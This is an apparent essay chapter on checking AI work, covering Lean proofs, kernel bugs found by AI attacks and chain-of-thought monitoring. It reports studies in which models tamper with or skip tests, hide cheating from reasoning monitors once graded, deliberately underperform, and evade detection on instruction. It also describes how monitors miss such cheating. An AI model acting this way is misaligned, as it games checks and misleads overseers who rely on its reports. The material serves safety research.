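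*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the inputs they could see or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Hiding the tests almost eliminated the cheating, but it also prevents models from using the tests to correct honest work.

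Better tests help too. Most programmers write example-based tests, each covering one input. Anthropic built an agent that infers general properties code should have, then tries many generated inputs to find one that breaks them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. People had to check the bugs extensively before reporting them, because an apparent failure may only mean that the agent inferred a property the code was never meant to have.

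### How much search a checker can support

Some arithmetic explains why the strictness of the check matters so much. Suppose that each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, that the checker accepts every right attempt, and that it accepts a wrong one with probability e. The system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × e).

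| Chance that one attempt is right | Checker accepts 1 wrong attempt in 100 | Checker accepts 1 in 10,000 | Checker accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% | 100% |

A strict checker is most useful on the hardest problems. A checker that accepts one in a hundred wrong answers works well for a model that is right half the time. But if the model solves a problem only once in a thousand attempts, ten out of eleven accepted answers are wrong, and more computing doesn't help because it produces false successes faster than real ones. With a checker that accepts no wrong answers, the developer needs about a thousand attempts on average and can then trust the result.

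The formula also overstates the reliability of fallible checkers, because it treats e as fixed. In practice e can rise, through reward hacking in training or because a model gets feedback on why its earlier attempts failed. A checker that applies fixed logical rules is as strict after ten thousand attempts as it was on the first, and a confident tone does not affect its result.

### Proofs that a program checks

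Lean provides such a checker. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) presents it as both a programming language and a proof assistant. A mathematician or a model writes a statement in Lean and then a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. If one step fails, the whole proof fails. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom uses Lean. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, and a model translates it into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker verifies. Mathematicians then write an explanation for human readers. On some open problems, the system has worked alone for about 24 hours before producing a complete proof.

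Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much search such a checker allows. According to Anthropic, a team of AI agents finished it in a little under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens of output. The proof is 13 million lines long, far more than any mathematician will read. People can know that the theorem holds without reading it, because Lean checked the proof and a second program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics that human experts have reviewed. The proof is more certain to be correct than an ordinary published one, but much harder to learn from.

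Checking at this scale also takes substantial computing resources. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean mathematics, describes an outside attempt to verify the 13 million lines. The blogger's own computer soon ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was invalid. According to the developers' account, relayed by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the proof exploited a fault in Lean's kernel, and the developers issued a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report. Lean (2026) lists three such faults that researchers found by using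 AI to attack the kernel, all now fixed. Persuasion can't get a false proof past the checker, but a long automated search may find a bug that no human would have tried to exploit. Running a second, independently written checker reduces this risk, since both are unlikely to have the same bug.

### 722 manuscripts and three withdrawals

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other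 two relied on.

None of the three faulty manuscripts had Lean code, and Lean catches mistakes such as a wrong sign. But if OpenAI had published only the manuscripts with code, it would also have held back roughly 390 others, none of which it had withdrawn by mid-November. In the earlier example, withholding 5% of correct results was a noticeable loss, and this check would have withheld about half. It would withhold fewer as translation into Lean gets cheaper, and OpenAI has promised to add more code as it obtains it.

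A paper can also come with Lean code that does not verify its main theorem. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

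Even when the code includes the main theorem, the statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A Lean version that allows a, b and c to be any "natural numbers" is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This mistake would come to light because no valid proof can exist, but a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would not.

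An expert can usually read the statement quickly, but not always. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant ones. People still have to check these definitions, though that is much less work than checking the full proof.

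### From fuzz tests to proofs about software

Formal proof also works on software. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) describes it as a long-standing gold standard that had been too expensive for almost everyone. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report using Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

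The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Even a fuzz test that runs for a year covers only the inputs it has tried. The project turned each test into a formal statement that the program never crashes, and Claude wrote a proof covering every input up to 64 megabytes. The proofs cover the compiled code, so they also rule out crashes that the compiler introduced. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, cites about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

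A proof attempt fails where the program has a bug, so the work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One of them, in libexpat, a library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow the program's memory. Everyone who uses the libraries benefits from the repairs. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not have paid for years of expert work. Lowering the cost of proofs reduces the alignment tax in Christiano's sense.

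Google DeepMind applied the same idea to the messaging service Signal. In *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a human-guided agent writes the specifications and a team of agents searches for proofs. A proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines (0.4% of the total) that people have to trust. Human attention is most useful on those 26,000 lines.

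Some of the benefit of machine-checked proofs goes directly to the developer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, had a model formalise some of the company's own software, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses the proof checker Lean to improve his own research. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean lets mathematicians build on strangers' work without having to take the proofs on trust. No law requires these uses, and adoption should grow as the price of formalisation falls.

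### When the required format gets in the way

Automatic checks need output that a program can read, and requiring a particular format can make a model less accurate. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on the same problems with and without a required format, such as JSON, which arranges data in labelled fields. The required format lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, often sharply in the strictest setting, which blocks any output that is not valid JSON. On tasks that only involved choosing a category, the strict format sometimes helped, presumably because it limited the model to the permitted answers.

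Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In one task, which required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in strict mode put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it wrote its answer before doing any of the reasoning.

Kurt (2024), of dottxt, replied in *Say What You Mean* that Tam and colleagues had used different and poorer prompts for the structured answers. Kurt reran three of the tasks on a small Llama model with matched prompts and the reasoning placed first. Structured answers then scored slightly higher than free-form ones, with 78% against 77% on word problems, 77% against 73% on joining letters, and 44% against 41% on keeping track of shuffled objects. The differences are small and dottxt sells software for structured output, but the rerun undermines the claim that structure is harmful in itself. Tam and colleagues had also found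 that letting the model answer freely and converting the answer afterwards recovers most of the lost accuracy, though it requires a second call.

### What nobody has specified

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Suppose a programmer specifies a list-reversing function only by requiring that applying it twice give back the original list. A function that returns every list unchanged meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, argue that the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and choosing assumptions.

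Models can write specifications too, but those also need checking. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on a set of programming problems in Lean. They judged 98.8% of its specifications arguably valid, while the benchmark's automatic comparison accepted 81.3%. The word "arguably" matters because whether a specification is right depends on what somebody wanted, which Lean cannot check.

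The guarantees for the 123 libraries have limits of this kind. They cover 239 specified ways into the code and a simplified model of the computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also concern crashes, and a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers these *logic bugs*, where software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, such as when a shop's website lets a customer apply the same discount code forty times. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs, so Anthropic tried four ways of having models look for them, and the simplest worked best.

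Work can be correct and still be objectionable for reasons that a proof doesn't cover. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that in August 2026 mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over new papers. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results, but the complaint was about academic norms.

The same gap matters more when we are worried about what a model is trying to do. A model could write a file-compression library that never crashes and always restores the original file, but also hides a copy of each file where an attacker can collect it. Proofs of the first two properties would be valid. A specification could forbid the copying, but only if somebody thought of it first, and the proof would still not show why the model had put it there.

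Much of the work that customers want from agents has no specification. If a company asks an agent whether to buy a competitor, the developer can check that the cited documents exist, that they support the claims and that the arithmetic is correct, but advice to make a ruinous purchase can pass all of those checks.

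## Readable reasoning and what it costs to keep

No test or proof can settle whether an agent should have recommended buying a competitor, but a monitor can read the model's reasoning for the recommendation. A line in the chain of thought such as "the client seems to want a yes" would be more useful to a reader than a page of accurate citations. Developers created this form of oversight by accident while trying to build models that could solve harder problems, because the method that worked also produced readable text.

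### How the same text helps the model and the monitor

A language model writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each. Suppose it is asked what 23 train tickets cost at 17 each if three passengers travel free and the rest get 10% off. A model that has to answer immediately must do the subtraction, the multiplication and the discount within the computation for the first token of its answer. If it can write out its steps first, it might write "20 people pay", then "20 × 17 = 340", then "340 − 34 = 306". Each line becomes part of the input for the next, so no single step has to be hard, and a longer problem takes more lines.

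Users originally asked chatbots to "think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to do this by rewarding right answers. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that OpenAI's researchers first became confident in mid-2023 that they could scale up this kind of training.

Reading a model's reasoning helps the monitor because the reasoning affects what the model does next. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that has to make failing tests pass. It can write the missing feature or tamper with the tests. If it first writes "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", it becomes more likely to tamper with the tests than to write the feature. That sentence also reveals the tampering to a monitor before the agent has changed any files. Because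 models learn from human writing before they learn to reason, their most useful reasoning is likely to be in ordinary human language.

Baker and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning only has to contain enough for a monitor to predict the behaviour in question, not everything that happens inside the model. The reasoning can fall short of this because it leaves out the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it, as when a model reasons in French and the monitor reads only English.

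### What a monitor gains by reading the reasoning

Baker and colleagues tested this while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model. The model had to add features to software so that all the tests passed, and it found two ways to cheat on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised a signal that made the testing software skip the tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model, monitored it. One version of the monitor saw only the trained model's actions and outputs, and the other also saw its reasoning.

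| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall | Share of alarms that matched either cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The last column understates both monitors' accuracy, since they were meant to flag any misbehaviour and some of the other alarms were probably right. The researchers could calculate the catch rates because a simple text search finds both cheats, but nobody knows how many subtler ones the monitor missed.

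OpenAI's monitor found the test-skipping cheat before the staff did, and the staff then repaired the faulty tasks that allowed it. A coding model that has learned to skip tests is a worse product, so OpenAI itself benefited from using the reasoning text to debug training.

A coding monitor covers only one kind of misbehaviour. In December 2025 OpenAI published a broader set of 13 evaluations across 24 environments in *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), divides them into three kinds. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and the monitor has to identify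 which one the model used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict whether the model did something that researchers can measure directly, such as cheating on a coding task.

The score is simple enough to work out by hand. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, who use it too, give it as

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate.

A monitor's score is its true positive rate (the share of real cases it flags) multiplied by its true negative rate (the share of innocent cases it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 90% of real cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, while one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so a monitor with a high score can still produce mostly false alarms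 if real cases are very rare.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models were also easier to monitor when they wrote more. The clearest exception was a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. Models were very hard to monitor on this test, possibly because a model doesn't need to write anything down to agree with someone.

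OpenAI also found that it could get more information from a model that had already answered by keeping the original reasoning in place and asking a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The new chain of thought helped the monitor, especially when the first one had been short. Giving the monitor only the model's reply to the question helped less, so the models disclosed more in their reasoning than in what they told the user. The extra step takes little compute, and a developer needs to run it only on the cases it wants to inspect. The results are preliminary and cover only a few kinds of question.

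Other researchers can now repeat much of this work because Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data sets and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

### A smaller model that writes more

Larger models do more computation for each token, so more of their reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. To see how much this matters, OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest using roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models with the same average score on three capability tests.

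Instead of running a large model at low reasoning effort, a developer could run a smaller model at higher effort. The smaller model could reach comparable capability and be easier to monitor, but it would need more compute, which is one form of the monitorability tax.

Some invented figures show how the tax works. Suppose the large model uses 4 units of computing per token and answers after 1,000 tokens, for a total of 4,000 units. The small one uses 1 unit per token but needs 6,000 tokens to do equally well, for a total of 6,000 units. The developer uses 50% more computing for an answer of the same quality, and the monitor gets six times as much text.

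But a developer willing to use 6,000 units could also use them on the large model, which could then write 1,500 tokens. OpenAI also compared smaller and larger models at the same larger budget, and the smaller model was slightly less capable but far more monitorable. So the tax is extra computing compared with running the large model at low effort, and a small loss of capability compared with giving the large model the same budget.

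The comparison leaves out delay. In the invented example, the small model would have to write six times as fast to finish at the same time. Someone waiting for a chatbot would notice the delay, while a company running an agent overnight might not. The evidence is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the smaller models might lose more on unfamiliar work.

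### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

A monitor that can find cheating in a model's reasoning can also be used in training, to penalize the reasoning it flags. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced agent. The agent could edit the tests but was told not to, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests but failed once they undid the agent's changes. They rewarded one version of the agent for passing the tests. A second version also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read its reasoning.

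The ungraded agent cheated increasingly often during training, but it stated its plans openly in its reasoning, and the monitor caught almost every case. The graded agent cheated less and produced more honest solutions throughout training. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical case, the agent discussed in its reasoning which files to look at and what to double-check, then rewrote a test to always pass. A company that looked only at the honest solutions and the lower rate of cheating would adopt the method at once.

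If training rewards an agent when a monitor finds no cheating in its reasoning, the agent can earn that reward by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Training reinforces both because the monitor can't tell them apart.

The researchers also compared grading with a less risky use of the same monitor. They left the training reward alone and had the monitor reject finished solutions, allowing the agent up to 32 attempts. Early in training, the graded agent solved more tasks honestly than the ungraded one and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the graded agent's cheating solutions began to get past the monitor much more often, while the ungraded agent's still rarely did. Midway through training, the ungraded agent often used up all 32 attempts without producing an acceptable solution, which takes a lot of compute but at least lets the developer find out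 that something is wrong.

In principle, a developer could grade the reasoning for a while and stop before the model starts hiding its cheating. Baker and colleagues could see when the hiding started because their tasks had a separate measure of cheating. Most real tasks have none, so the researchers suggest that developers leave the chain of thought ungraded and accept the lost improvement as a monitorability tax. Hiding was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because the monitor saw only the reasoning and could not check it against the model's actions. More complicated cheats may also be hard to carry out without writing down the plan.

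The result complicates the case for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues hoped that rewarding good steps would make reasoning easier to check, but grading the reasoning also encourages a model to write what the grader rewards. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer might still grade only part of the reasoning. DeepSeek had already left the content of R1-Zero's reasoning ungraded for performance reasons. Where rewarding only the outcome is already the best way to train a model, a developer loses little performance by leaving the reasoning ungraded.

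Keeping reasoning readable costs more when a developer wants to show it to customers. A model may write out dangerous details about a chemical while deciding to refuse a request, so displayed reasoning would have to follow the same content rules as an answer. Training the model to follow those rules in its reasoning would apply the pressure that Baker and colleagues warn about. The developer can instead pay for a separate model to summarize the reasoning for customers, which leaves the original untouched.

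### Accidental grading

A policy of not grading the reasoning also depends on careful engineering, because a training run can use many graders and any of them might receive the reasoning by mistake. OpenAI built a system to search its past runs for such mistakes and found that graders had received chains of thought during some of the training of released models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research assesses the company's evidence that this did little damage and mostly agrees with the company.

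OpenAI mainly argued that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got the same score. Redwood's reviewer judged that this removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models.

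Training might still have suppressed rare remarks in the model's reasoning. Suppose the reasoning mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, so the penalty would fall on about 15 attempts in a million. Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to leave such remarks out without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even then, the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but the public would have lost an early warning about the model's aims.

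Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of the training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning to argue that the models were safe, and so had not made preserving it a top priority. Developers have little reason to do the engineering that protects readable reasoning if they don't benefit much from it.

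### Training models to reason readably

A developer can also try to make the reasoning more readable, which has a different drawback from leaving it alone. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this with a *prover-verifier game*. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes a game in which a weak model, the verifier, has to learn to reject bad answers from a stronger and deliberately misaligned model, the prover. If the developer then rewards strong models for answers that the verifier can check, a correct argument that is too difficult for the verifier gets less reward than a simpler one. Legibility therefore reduces accuracy whenever the verifier can't follow the best available argument.

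Roytburg and colleagues looked for signs of such a conflict in existing models. They collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They then gave two small models progressively longer portions of each chain, from the first few per cent to the whole, and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly. They call the average success rate *transfer utility*, which is high if a weaker model can use the reasoning from early on. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all the large models had solved.

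| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 4th |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 5th |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 10th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 11th |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th | 2nd |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2nd | 12th |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 1st |

The most accurate model came second to last for transfer utility, but one of the next two most accurate came first. Across all 12 models, accuracy and transfer utility had a fairly weak negative correlation (−0.39). The more obvious pattern in these seven rows is that the models that wrote most helped the small models most, although the rankings stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for length. Buyers who choose a model for its accuracy therefore won't necessarily get readable reasoning with it. But these results don't show that making a given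 model more legible would make it less accurate, because the 12 models differ in far more than legibility.

Transfer utility also predicted how well weak monitors could check reasoning in mathematics and logic. The connection was weaker for questions that depend on facts the monitor may not know.

Ordinary training sometimes improves monitorability by itself. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models with rewards for correct answers and the right format, and tracked the monitorability score described above. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 steps, when the score rose by between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09. Training only on science questions lowered the score on some tests. Capability kept improving in most runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and sometimes negative.

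The most useful training data was instruction-following tasks, in which a model must satisfy explicit requirements such as a word limit. Xiong and colleagues took models already trained on mathematics, code and science and trained them for a further 600 steps on these tasks. Peak monitorability was 0.64 for the larger model and 0.57 for the smaller, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without such data. Developers already want models that follow instructions, so they have reason to do this training anyway. But the models' answers did not come to depend more on their reasoning. The gains coincided with less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt. Many of the tests place a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence, so a model might score better simply because it is more likely to mention what is in the prompt.

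Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, made monitorability a training target without letting a monitor grade anything. Their method asks how much a chain of thought helps to predict the output that follows it. The model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, each chain earns

log (probability of its output given this chain ÷ average probability of that output over all the chains).

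Suppose the model writes four chains, and the first chain's answer has probability 0.8 after that chain and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the first chain gets a reward of log (0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because a monitor would learn nothing new about the answer from reading the chain. A model might exploit this reward by inventing a private code, in which an innocent phrase means "now cheat". To discourage that, the method penalises the model for changing which outputs it produces after a given chain. Most of the training pressure falls on the least informative chains.

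They tried it on the original GPT-OSS-120B and on a version they had trained to reason briefly, as a developer might do to save money. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Version of the model | GPQA-Diamond (science) | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, after monitorability training | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
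| Shortened reasoning | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Shortened reasoning, after monitorability training | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

Monitorability training had almost no effect on the original model's accuracy. The three-point gain on AIME amounts to fewer than two of its 60 problems. Shortening the reasoning had lowered AIME accuracy by 19 points and reduced monitorability somewhat. Monitorability training then recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. The typical chain of reasoning on those questions fell from 681 tokens to 230 with shortening, then rose to about 311. That is about a third more text than in the shortened version but less than half as much as in the original, so whether it counts as a drawback depends on which version it is compared with.

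In the other experiments, a smaller model's chains of thought roughly doubled in length on a set of ethical questions but became shorter on three tests of harmful requests, where monitors still predicted unsafe answers better. Rewarding a model simply for writing more did not reproduce most of the gains.

Anwar and colleagues also trained a small coding model to cheat on tests while keeping the cheating out of its reasoning. They then applied their method, which partly undid the damage.

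| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Solutions that pass honestly | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |

A developer starting from such a model would improve both safety and performance, but would still have a model that cheats on a quarter of its tasks and a monitor that misses most of the cheating. Anwar and colleagues say further work has to show whether the improvements survive more training or a model that tries to evade its monitor. Scoring alternative chains also takes a lot of compute for agents that take many steps.

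Together with Baker's experiment, this work suggests that what developers give up for readable reasoning depends on how they train for it. Rewarding a model for passing a monitor's checks improved performance at first but later made the monitoring unreliable. Accuracy stayed about the same when models were rewarded for chains of thought that predict the output, at least in models well behind the current frontier.

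### Why the opportunity is fragile

In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which called monitoring written reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The opportunity is fragile because readable reasoning began as a by-product. Ordinary training rewards the answer, not the readability of the reasoning, so a developer can lose that readability while making an unrelated improvement.

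Baker and colleagues list several ways reasoning could become harder to monitor. Tokens cost money, so developers have a reason to shorten the reasoning or to adopt designs that do more computation per token. Larger models may need to write less to solve the same problem. With enough reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning might drift from human language into a form that still works for the model but that no monitor can read. Asking customers which answer they prefer could also have an effect if they see a summary of the reasoning and it influences their choice. Only the first two save the developer money directly, but all of them could happen without anyone wanting less oversight.

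Redwood Research points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a fault in one model's reasoning could also pass to its successors. Redwood suspects that this route, along with pressure on answers that spills over into the reasoning, may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

OpenAI measured monitorability across two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found little decline, with some improvement early on. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI did not rule out a decline with much more training.

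A faulty reward can make a model's reasoning uninformative even if nobody grades the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task told the model to stay under a word limit but rewarded it for exceeding the limit. Another rewarded it for preferring Gemini's answers to Claude's when people had rated them equal, and the third rewarded code that passed only some tests. The models learned to do what was rewarded, and on average 87% of their outputs broke the instructions. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of those outputs. On the word-limit task, models reasoned about keeping within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length.

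Baker's ungraded agent had announced its cheating, so the two results seem to conflict, but the tasks may explain the difference. Editing a test file takes several deliberate steps, which a model may need to plan in writing, whereas running over a word limit takes no planning. Yan and Hewitt's prompt also contained no hint for the reasoning to mention, which made monitoring harder than in many earlier tests.

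Researchers partly repaired the damage to monitorability. They showed a language model examples of outputs with high and low rewards, asked it to guess what was being rewarded, and added the guess to the training prompts. The models being trained then began to write about the real target, and their monitorability scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. A developer could use this method without knowing in advance what is wrong with its reward, but would need to generate and test guesses for each task.

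Supporters of monitoring answer much of this by arguing that the dangerous cases are the hard ones. If a model can't carry out a complicated plan without writing it down, its reasoning should reveal the plan when it matters most. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests that argument by extending OpenAI's score to count only cases where the model needs the written reasoning to reach its answer. Monitoring still failed in some of those cases. A model that needs the text for one part of a task can leave out other things that influenced the result. For example, an agent could write out every calculation in a takeover bid without mentioning that it favoured the buyer's friend.

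The reply also holds only while models need the text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than earlier models, in an account quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models become more intelligent.

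## How more capable models came to need less readable reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven important facts about the release, including that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research, and its staff helped write Korbak et al. (2025), which asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Astra is therefore a test of whether a developer that wants readable reasoning will give up capability to keep it.

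How much performance OpenAI would have to give up depends on why the reasoning became less useful to monitors. If a new design caused the change, OpenAI could go without the design. If the training data caused it, OpenAI could change the data, perhaps without losing much performance. But if better models need to write less because they are better, OpenAI would have to give up that improvement as the monitorability tax.

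### What Astra's monitors could see

OpenAI published its measurements in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, mostly on the tests OpenAI had introduced in December 2025. One version of the monitor received only the chain of thought, another received only actions and outputs, and a third received everything.

The version of the monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths, although the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. The version that saw everything also did worse at most lengths, while the version that saw only actions did better. On two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint that had influenced them. On two others the monitor had misread Sol's behaviour, so the higher score didn't mean that Astra was more open.

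Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. Shorter chains make the product faster and cheaper, but they also give OpenAI's monitor less to read.

Length doesn't account for the whole gap. In one test, researchers added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the model's reasoning read like an independent argument for each answer, and the monitor had trouble detecting the influence even in long chains. A test of destructive actions showed a similar gap. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around a constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as an ordinary way of organising the code. OpenAI doesn't treat this as proof of deliberate concealment,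 but a monitor has to check Astra's descriptions more sceptically to notice the workaround.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave without being detected, and it succeeded more often than Sol had, particularly when told to underperform on purpose. In most of these tests, a monitor with access to both the reasoning and the actions still caught all or nearly all of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in practice. Deliberate underperformance is the exception because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch this reliably, which is a problem for any test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

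Astra showed no sign of being able to hide long, necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI takes this to mean the danger is largely limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. That may be too hopeful, because a model can write out the reasoning it needs for a task and still leave out its aim.

### Control over the reasoning, and less need for it

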